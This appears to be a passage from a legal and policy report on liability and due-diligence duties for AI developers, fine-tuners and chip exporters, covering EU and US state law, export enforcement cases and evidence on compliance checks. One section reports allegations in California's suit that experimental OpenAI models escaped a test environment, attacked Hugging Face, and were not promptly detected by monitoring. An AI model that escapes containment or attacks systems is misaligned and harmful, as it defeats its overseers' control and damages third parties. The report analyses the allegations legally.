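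Breaches of the duties above lead to fines and orders. The people harmed get compensation through other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised version, which covers products placed on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software and AI systems.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive sets no compute threshold, so someone who spent a few cents removing a model's safeguards and then sold the result could be liable for an injury it caused. A modifier can defend itself by showing that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. That will often be hard to prove after fine-tuning, which adjusts parameters throughout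 a model.

The original developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component that someone else built into a product with its consent. It has a defense if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would protect a university that publishes a model, but perhaps not a company that publishes one to win customers.

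Knowledge matters a little even under these strict rules. Blycha and colleagues note that a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, and countries may restrict this defense.

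The directive doesn't help F's borrowers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as paying too much interest. The borrowers would have to rely on national laws about credit, discrimination or negligence.

### Reasonable care in Colorado, intent in Texas

American states apply very different tests to the same conduct. Colorado's 2024 AI act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in lending, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that maintained a risk management program, assessed the system's impact and gave the required notices could rely on a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

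Colorado's act also covered fine-tuners. Anyone who deliberately changed a system became a developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This is a better test for small changes than the Commission's, because it depends on the effect of the change rather than the amount of compute used. However, the fine-tuner has to test the model to know whether it has become a developer.

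In 2025, the Colorado legislature postponed the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In its 2026 session, it considered a replacement based on notices and explanations instead of a duty of care. Lenders in Colorado should check which version is in force before relying on the 2024 text.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse result for one group isn't enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that finds its own violation by testing has a defense. Federally insured lenders that comply with banking law count as complying with the discrimination rule.

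The table compares what happens to a lender without federal insurance, assuming that neighborhood closely tracks ethnicity in the consumer group's pairs.

| Rule | The lender never checks, and nobody complains | The lender reads the report and changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Breaks the duty to monitor | Also breaks the duty to report and suspend |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Probably lacks reasonable care, since discrimination in lending is a well-known risk | Lacks it more clearly, because the risk is now known |
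| Texas's act | No violation | Probably none, unless other evidence shows that it wanted the difference |

Under the Texas test, the lender could learn exactly what the model was doing and keep using it, because knowing about a result isn't the same as intending it. One advantage of this test is that a lender can audit its model without fear that the audit will create liability. Under Colorado's 2024 test, an audit that found bias would have required the lender to act, but skipping the audit would have been evidence of carelessness.

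### Garcia: a supplier that allegedly knew the product

Courts have begun to decide how far up the supply chain responsibility extends. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on an app made by Character Technologies, a company founded by two former Google engineers. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had supplied cloud computing and later licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

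In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Google said in its defense that it was a separate company and had not created, designed or managed the app.

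Conway accepted two theories against Google, component-maker liability and aiding and abetting. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating its part into the final product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had done so with its models. Google's knowledge mattered to the aiding and abetting theory. Conway found it plausible that Google actually knew the product was dangerous, since its own staff had earlier warned about the risks of the technology the founders worked on. She also found that Google's giving the company access to cloud infrastructure could count as substantial help.

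That ruling is in tension with *Taamneh*, where the platforms' services to ISIS were too routine to count as aiding and abetting. The cases differ in that Google allegedly knew one product, its makers and its particular danger, whereas the platforms had billions of users between them and treated ISIS like any other user. But the ruling is weak authority, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families before any court decided what Google knew.

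The component theory would be a weak basis for holding the developer of F's model responsible, because the developer published the weights and had no part in what F did with them. If the developer's engineers had spent a month helping F adapt the model, the developer would look more like Google as described in Garcia. So would a compute provider that had read the complaints about F's model and then offered F a discount to expand.

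### California's suit against OpenAI

In California's case against OpenAI, no customer came between the developer and the harm. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a model host, for about two and a half days. The state sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and deliberately left out safeguards while testing them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

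The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order the company to end. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants.

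The parties dispute what OpenAI knew. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is conscious disregard, but missing one may be only carelessness. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it, days later. That would be a strong defense under a rule that required actual knowledge, but the state uses the late discovery as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

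The state may not have to settle the question to win. It generally doesn't need to prove intent under the Unfair Competition Law, but judges consider willfulness when they set the penalty, much as OFAC does. The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017, a California appeals court held manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they actually knew the danger. OpenAI could argue the state has to prove the same kind of knowledge. The state could reply that the paint companies sold a product for others to use, whereas OpenAI ran the tests itself.

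The number of violations could matter more than the defendants' state of mind. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted every customer misled by OpenAI's safety promises, the penalty would be far larger. Complying with the court's orders about testing could cost more than either penalty.

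OpenAI has so far responded to the suit in public. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. The first argument may help OpenAI show that such models are difficult to contain and that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

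## The enforcement record: what was proved and what it cost

No court has yet decided what OpenAI knew. In export control, BIS and the Justice Department have obtained nearly $400 million from three companies in cases related to chips and military technology, and prosecutors have charged a growing number of people with smuggling. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a consulting firm's survey, covers five of the seven cases in the table. Much of the evidence in the smuggling cases still consists of allegations.

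| Case | Conduct | Evidence of knowledge | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE Connectivity, August 2024 | Shipped low-level parts to buyers tied to Chinese military programs | Awareness that some parts were for drones | High-probability test | $5.8 million |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university under another name | Signs noticed by staff in several departments | "Reason to know" for BIS; willfulness for the guilty plea | More than $140 million |
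| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Sent at least $160 million of AI chips to China and Hong Kong | False labels and intermediaries | Willfulness | Criminal prosecutions |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Shipped chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company through South Korea | Not needed for a civil penalty | Strict liability | $252 million |
| Liaw and others, March 2026 | Allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China | A senior executive allegedly directed the scheme | Willfulness | Charges, revised in December |
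| Thai front company, March 2026 | Allegedly bought controlled chips for China | Alleged use of a front company | Willfulness | Charges against three people |
| TSMC, discovered October 2024 | Made about $500 million of wafers that Sophgo diverted to Huawei | Sophgo presented the chips as its own | Undecided | Potential $1 billion penalty |

### Cadence: what each department had seen

Cadence Design Systems sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, whose members generally can't receive US items without a license. Cadence kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was the university under another name. On July 28, 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in a joint resolution with the Justice Department and BIS.

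BIS assembled its account of what Cadence knew from small facts that different people held. Carlson, in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, goes through them department by department:

- Sales staff treated the center as a key account, sent documents to its employees at university email addresses, and associated it with the university's supercomputers.
- Technical staff met people they had earlier identified as university personnel, and installed hardware at university sites.
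- Finance staff noticed that the center had no internet presence and no credit history they could find.
- Legal staff, while moving the center's contracts to a company called Phytium, wrote that the two were "related with respect to all these transactions".

The center's address also closely matched one on the university's campus, and some employees in China wrote the center's acronym next to the university's Chinese name.

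Cadence employed one export control officer until at least 2019, and nobody alleged that this officer knew about the violations. Under what Carlson calls the collective knowledge doctrine, an investigator can infer that a company knew something by combining what its employees knew separately. Intent can't be combined this way, and criminal export cases require willfulness, so Cadence's guilty plea presumably depended on what particular employees intended.

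Appeals courts have disagreed about the doctrine. In 1987 one court upheld its use against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. In 2010 another rejected it as proof of knowledge in a fraud case against the government contractor SAIC, reasoning that it amounted to a loose kind of constructive knowledge. Cadence gave up the chance to rely on the 2010 decision when it settled.

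Carlson concedes that compliance staff can't survey the whole company about every sale. He recommends that when a red flag appears, they ask who else is likely to have relevant information. For Firm F's reseller, that would mean asking the engineer who set up F's account and the clerk who chases its invoices.

After Cadence made inquiries, the center assured it in a January 2019 letter that no prohibited user was involved, and Phytium later gave similar assurances about military use. BIS lets an exporter rely on a customer's word only if there are no red flags, and the center was itself under suspicion. After it stopped selling to the center, Cadence transferred the center's hardware, software and technology to Phytium. The transfer was another violation because it broke General Prohibition Ten.

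In the settlement, BIS concluded that Cadence had reason to know that the center was an alias, or at least knew of circumstances that "should have prompted further due diligence". The second alternative is looser than the EAR's definition of knowledge, which doesn't include it. Whether something should have prompted an inquiry depends on what a reasonable company would have done, but BIS withdrew its 2004 proposal for a reasonable-person test two years after making it.

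The difference probably didn't matter for Cadence, whose staff used both names for the same customer. It would matter for a company that had only the kind of evidence the finance department had. A missing website is a reason to ask questions, but most customers without one aren't military universities.

Another part of the case is closer to a model host's position. Several customers went on downloading controlled software after BIS put them on the Entity List, because Cadence's system for cutting them off had gaps. Those downloads were violations whether or not anyone at Cadence approved them. A host or API provider could make the same mistake if it blocks restricted customers at sign-up but doesn't check existing accounts when the list changes.

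### TE Connectivity and Applied Materials

BIS had already used the high-probability test against TE Connectivity, a Pennsylvania company that agreed on August 15, 2024, to pay $5.8 million. Carlson's main text dates the settlement to 2025, but his footnote gives 2024, as does Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024), published a month after the settlement.

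TE had shipped parts to companies tied to China's hypersonic weapons, drone and military electronics programs. Some of the parts were EAR99 items, which the EAR cover but the Commerce Control List doesn't name, and which usually need no license. BIS applied a catch-all rule because TE either knew of drone-related uses or was aware of a high probability of them.

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid far more in a case where BIS didn't need to prove knowledge. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million for shipping equipment through its South Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Alvarez & Marsal describes this as the second-largest standalone penalty in BIS's history and the maximum the law allowed. The maximum is the greater of about $374,000 per violation and twice the value of the transaction, so the penalty implies about $126 million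 of shipments.

Applied settled for the maximum fine, so settling did not reduce the fine. It probably settled to keep its ability to export, which BIS can take away. As a condition of the settlement, the compliance staff responsible for the shipments lost their jobs.

### TSMC and Sophgo

In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the parts, presented them as its own products and passed them to Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the wafers were worth about $500 million.

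On August 6, 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to BIS that TSMC still faced a "potential $1 billion penalty". That would be twice the estimated value of the wafers, which matches the formula for the statutory maximum.

Moolenaar writes that, before BIS introduced its presumption for foundries in January 2025, a Chinese company could simply lie about a chip's specifications and final user. He doesn't accuse TSMC of having suspected Sophgo. If TSMC believed the lie, it has a good defense to any charge that requires knowledge. But strict liability may also apply, in which case TSMC's ignorance would mainly help it negotiate the size of the penalty.

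The letter was mostly about a different problem, Moolenaar's fear that a foundry might conclude it no longer had to check its customers. The worldwide license requirement behind the foundry presumption had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. The November 2026 rule should have settled this, since BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption.

### The smuggling prosecutions

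Smugglers usually leave less doubt about what they knew. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors said that people working for the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fake company, which is hard to explain innocently. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty two months earlier.

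Prosecutors brought two more cases in March 2026. In one, they accused two US citizens and a Chinese national of using a front company in Thailand to obtain controlled chips for China. In the other, they accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other people of diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Alvarez & Marsal put the value at $2.5 billion and emphasize that prosecutors blamed senior management, not junior staff acting without the company's knowledge.

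About a week after Liaw's indictment, an investor filed a class action against Super Micro. The complaint alleges that the company misled shareholders by not disclosing that many of its server sales to Chinese companies broke export rules and that its compliance program had serious weaknesses. Under the SEC's antifraud rule, the investors would have to prove that the company was at least reckless, so they may uncover evidence of what managers knew that an export settlement would not make public.

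A joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026) counted seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration by mid-November. It also described export penalties as eighteen times higher than under President Biden, but gave no penalty totals. BIS's largest standalone penalty, $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate, dates from 2023, when Biden was in office. The number of defendants is therefore better evidence of the government's efforts than the penalty comparison.

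### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that dates from 2023, is the most prominent compute provider under investigation. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

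On December 8, 2026, prosecutors revised the indictment of Liaw to include Megaspeed. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national, paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. They say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. They have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part.

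Megaspeed denies the allegations against it (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). But the Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of which have Megaspeed in their names.

Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and returned on November 23, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). He was chief executive when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, although Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, had called him the former chief executive the day before. The reason for his departure, an affair he had acknowledged with Alice Huang, bears on what he knew. US officials suspect Alice Huang, who is not related to him, of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies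 that she was involved in espionage, and Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information.

Huang told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to an edited transcript (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). He said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines then go to data centers and cloud companies, and that there are "leakages" along the way. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

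Huang's account of Megaspeed had changed during the week. On December 1 he told House investigators in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he instead wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson points out that proof of diversion wouldn't necessarily contradict the second version, which concerns only what Huang believed.

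Under the EAR's high-probability test, though, someone can have knowledge of diversion without having concluded that it is happening. Huang's own belief also wouldn't settle what Nvidia knew, because BIS, following its approach to Cadence, could ask what Nvidia's sales, finance and technical staff had each noticed.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "willful blindness". According to the committee's Republicans, Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done, or why it had stopped selling. But a chief executive's failure to remember one customer proves neither the belief nor the deliberate avoidance that the legal doctrine requires. Nvidia's file on Megaspeed would be much better evidence.

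Huang also argued that Nvidia struggles to control diversion because it probably happens among its "customer's customer's customer". That reasonably describes how little a chip seller can see, but Megaspeed was closer to Nvidia than that. Huang testified that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia held for new cloud customers. In an opening statement transcribed in Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about chip sales. The edited transcript also includes her charge that he had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. If Nvidia did count them, it had unusually good access to this customer.

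Megaspeed's ownership could matter more than any of this. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that a holding company belonging to Alice Huang had owned Megaspeed. Jensen Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company and remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to Decoding Fox News. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was based in China, which no public evidence yet shows, supplying it with advanced chips required a license from November 2023 on, probably regardless of what Nvidia believed.

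Nvidia's strongest evidence is that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, even though Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and Nvidia says it had received no "is informed" letter. BIS's guidance recommends this for an exporter whose doubts remain. Fortune reported that Huang told senators Nvidia stopped because Megaspeed refused to open some boxes, presumably during an inspection. The harder question is what Nvidia's staff had noticed before then.

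In the commentary *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, strategic analyst Caro (2026) argues that Nvidia's business never depended on knowing where its chips went. In fiscal 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or $23.7 billion, but under 2 percent of its shipments went there. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices, which is plausible, since an American cloud company with a billing office in Singapore would create the same gap. The figures are therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but they show that Nvidia couldn't use a customer's billing address to tell where its chips were.

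Caro also recalls that in May 2025 Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." BIS had published its red flags for chip diversion on May 13, and reports of Huang's remark appeared by May 17. The government has said only that investigators asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed records sometime in May, so it is unclear whether Huang spoke before or after the request.

The Commerce Department's conduct helps Nvidia. The department suspected Megaspeed from 2024 but apparently never sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license. Such a letter would have made Nvidia's beliefs irrelevant. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration didn't share its concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate committee on December 17, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*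 (2026).

### What the cases rested on

Of the seven cases in the table, the three smuggling prosecutions depend on actual knowledge. BIS relied on the high-probability test in only two cases, Cadence and TE Connectivity, though it also alleged that TE was actually aware, and Cadence's guilty plea also required willfulness. Applied Materials could owe its penalty even if it knew nothing, and BIS hasn't said publicly what it thinks TSMC knew.

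BIS did not use the knowledge standard in any of these cases to punish a company that had received no warning. Cadence's staff, for example, had seen the university's name, address and buildings. The record gives little support to the fear that BIS will treat one overlooked red flag as knowledge, despite the loose wording of the Cadence settlement. It also gives careful companies little guidance, because there is no published case in which BIS examined a reasonable inquiry and found it sufficient.

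None of the companies penalized in these cases for failing to investigate a customer was a compute provider, model host or fine-tuner. Megaspeed is a compute provider, but prosecutors allege that its servers went to China, not that it rented computing power carelessly. Microsoft's 2023 settlements come closer, but they involved software sales through resellers.

Alvarez & Marsal warn that prosecutors already have a theory of liability for remote access. They cite a case in which three people, one an active-duty soldier, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy after sharing login details that let overseas IT workers, believed to be North Korean, into US networks. One received a year in prison and had to forfeit more than $193,000. These defendants shared their credentials deliberately, so the case is of little help in judging whether a data center would be liable for failing to find out who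 its customer was.

There are good reasons for the gap. Until November 19, 2026, the EAR didn't clearly restrict ordinary rentals, and existing data centers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses. Export cases also take a long time. Cadence settled in 2025 for violations that ran from 2015 to 2020. At that pace, the first penalty for a careless rental to a customer like Firm F might not come until the 2030s.

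### Larger fines for a standard no court has tested

BIS wants heavier penalties. David Peters, its assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treat its fines "as a mere cost of doing business". He compared BIS's limit of about $374,000 per violation with the $1.2 million allowed under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons. Congress has since been considering legislation that would quadruple the maximum fines, double the time limit for bringing a case and reward whistleblowers, according to *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers*, a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis about a podcast.

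The effect of raising the maximum fine depends on the size of the sale, because the maximum is the greater of a fixed amount and twice the price. An exporter who illegally sells one AI server for $250,000 now faces a fine of up to $500,000. If Congress quadrupled only the fixed amount, that maximum would rise to about $1.5 million, but the maximum for a $50 million order would remain $100 million. Quadrupling the fixed amount alone would therefore do most to deter small illegal sales, while the largest smuggling cases already involve the threat of prison.

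A longer time limit would affect more companies. If the limit were ten years instead of five, BIS could bring a case in 2036 over a customer that a reseller accepted in 2026. The reseller would need to keep its file on that customer for a decade, because the employees who remembered the decision might have left.

Rewards for whistleblowers would address the problem in the Cadence case, where the person responsible for compliance was not among those who had noticed the signs. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026, would go further by requiring chipmakers to report credible information about possible diversion. A company in Nvidia's position could then not respond to its suspicions just by ending sales.

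None of this would clarify what "reason to know" means. Critics of enforcing law through settlements often complain that no judge reviews the agency's interpretation. Other companies then treat the agency's wording as the rule, because fighting it would risk a large fine and the loss of export privileges. Juries have applied the high-probability test in bribery cases, but neither Cadence nor TE asked a court whether failing to follow up on warnings satisfies the version in export rules. A challenge is even less likely where strict liability also applies, because winning an argument about knowledge might only reduce the penalty.

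The pending smuggling trials may not do much to clarify how much a careless supplier should have discovered, either. Prosecutors have to prove willfulness, so juries will hear mainly about people accused of hiding where the servers were going. A ruling on that question would probably require a case against a company that made some inquiries, missed the truth and refused to settle.

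## Whether diligence duties change behavior

A duty to investigate reduces harm only if companies carry out the checks, the checks catch wrongdoers, and the wrongdoers can't easily go elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions separately, and mostly outside AI. The clearest evidence on whether companies carry out the checks comes from researchers who posed as customers.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

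Firm F relies on a holding company to hide its Chinese parent. The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, require firms that set up companies for customers to find out who the real owner is. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, tested how easily someone can buy a company anonymously by posing as consultants who wanted confidentiality and asking these firms what identity documents they needed.

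The full experiment, in 2010 and 2011, involved more than 7,000 emails to about 3,800 firms in some 180 countries. The researchers chose at random which customer wrote to each firm. The ordinary customer came from a wealthy country with little corruption. One riskier customer came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement. Another came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Some emails from ordinary customers mentioned FATF's rule or offered extra money for confidentiality. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, gives the results for firms outside the United States, as percentages of the emails sent:

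| Customer | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted uncertified ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Mentioned FATF's rule | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Offered extra money | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

The rules call for more scrutiny of riskier customers, but firms responded to risk mainly by not replying. They were 13 percentage points less likely to reply to the terrorism customer than to the ordinary one. Because the researchers assigned customers at random, this gap was probably a reaction to the email, so some firms probably did screen. Firms that replied asked for much the same documents from each type of customer. Of the firms that replied, 16 percent asked the ordinary customer for no ID, compared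 with 13 percent for the terrorism customer and 19 percent for the corruption customer. Mentioning FATF's rule made almost no difference, which suggests that ignorance of the rule wasn't the main problem.

Across all countries, including the United States, firms asked for no identification in 22 percent of the replies and accepted an uncertified copy in another 26 percent. American firms rarely replied, but more than 40 percent of those that did would set up a company without any ID. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a customer would have had to email about 10 firms in wealthy OECD countries to get an untraceable company, and more than 25 in offshore tax havens. Foreign governments had spent years pressing the tax havens to tighten their rules.

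The same paper compared the experiment's results with a database of countries' laws on financial secrecy. Countries with stricter laws had more compliant firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance between countries.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments tightened their rules on company ownership. The share of emails that produced an offer without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and his coauthors treat this as a lack of improvement, not proof of decline, because the two rounds covered different lists of firms. One of the main reforms of the decade was the public register of owners, but the British register didn't verify entries, including one that named Jesus Christ as the owner.

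### Banks that checked everyone the same way

Many company-formation firms are tiny and face little supervision. Banks are a harder test because they have compliance departments and can face enormous fines. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real companies in jurisdictions with different reputations, including Papua New Guinea, the British Virgin Islands and New Zealand. They then sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking to open an account.

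The published abstract, reproduced with the *Replication Data* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman), calls the banks "moderately responsive to risk" but says the effects were small. An early conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), had called them "remarkably insensitive", but the milder published wording is the safer summary. Banks refused the riskiest customers somewhat more often but did not ask them for more documents. The customer's claimed revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference. In a survey, 116 scholars had predicted much larger effects.

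The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed scripts, with employees asking everyone for the same documents however suspicious or profitable a customer seems. FATF's president similarly complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers made sure forms were correct but "don't focus on the real risks".

The experiment has two main weaknesses. Only 22.7 percent of the emails got a reply, although about 75 percent of banks had ignored a harmless test question beforehand, so most of the failures to reply probably had nothing to do with risk. The experiment also measured only what banks asked for by email, so it could not detect any harder questions they might ask before opening an account.

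The company-formation results apply directly to AI, because F would buy its holding company from one of these firms. A reseller that accepts F's incorporation papers is relying on a check that the formation firm may never have made. The bank results apply best to the sign-up process of a large cloud company, where staff also work from a checklist. They are a weaker guide to a year's rental of 1,000 chips, which the two sides would negotiate over weeks.

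### Conflict minerals: reports without answers

In the experiments, a firm only had to ask its own customer for a document. The US conflict minerals rule requires companies to trace their supplies back through many earlier sellers, as a deployer would have to do to trace a model's training data. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies that report to the SEC and need these minerals for their products must ask where they came from. If the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighboring country, the companies must investigate further and publish a report, but they may still buy them.

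Most companies filed the required reports, but many could not trace their minerals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 1,321 filings in 2014, the first year, and estimated from a sample that 67 percent of the companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups. The share that could identify the country of origin rose to about half the next year and then changed little for some time. Tracing is difficult because a phone maker may be many steps away from a mine, and smelters mix ore from different sources, much as AI training mixes data.

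Studies found that the law made conditions worse for civilians in Congo. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) compared areas with different minerals before and after the law and found that looting of civilians increased and that battles between armed groups shifted toward gold-mining areas, where trade was harder to regulate. Nik Stoop and colleagues (2018) extended the data to 2015. They estimated that in a territory with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent. Parker and two other colleagues reported in 2016 that infant deaths near the affected mines rose from about 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, probably because families had lost their income.

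Many buyers responded to the US conflict minerals law by avoiding eastern Congo altogether. But Congo's president also suspended mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, so the effects of the law and the suspension are hard to separate. Armed groups were also splitting and fighting for other reasons. In 2024 the GAO found no evidence that the SEC's rule implementing the law had reduced violence, and it found that the rule was associated with the spread of violence around small gold mines.

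The tracing result applies to AI better than the violence result does. Companies will probably file reports on time about components whose origins they can't establish. The armed groups were able to move to gold because it was valuable and easy to smuggle, and developers with dangerous aims could move to open-weight models or unregulated data centers. Honest customers of small data centers in Malaysia are roughly comparable to Congo's miners, but losing a chip rental is much less serious than losing the income that feeds a family.

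### Criminal money and dropped customers

Banks' anti-money-laundering duties are the largest experiment in making private companies investigate their customers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that from 2010 to 2014 European authorities froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers.

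These figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They are also a poor measure of whether the checks work, since they leave out crimes that people abandoned because they couldn't bank the money, and records that helped the police in other ways. Still, estimates that trillions of dollars of criminal money get through are hard to reconcile with the idea that the checks deter most money launderers.

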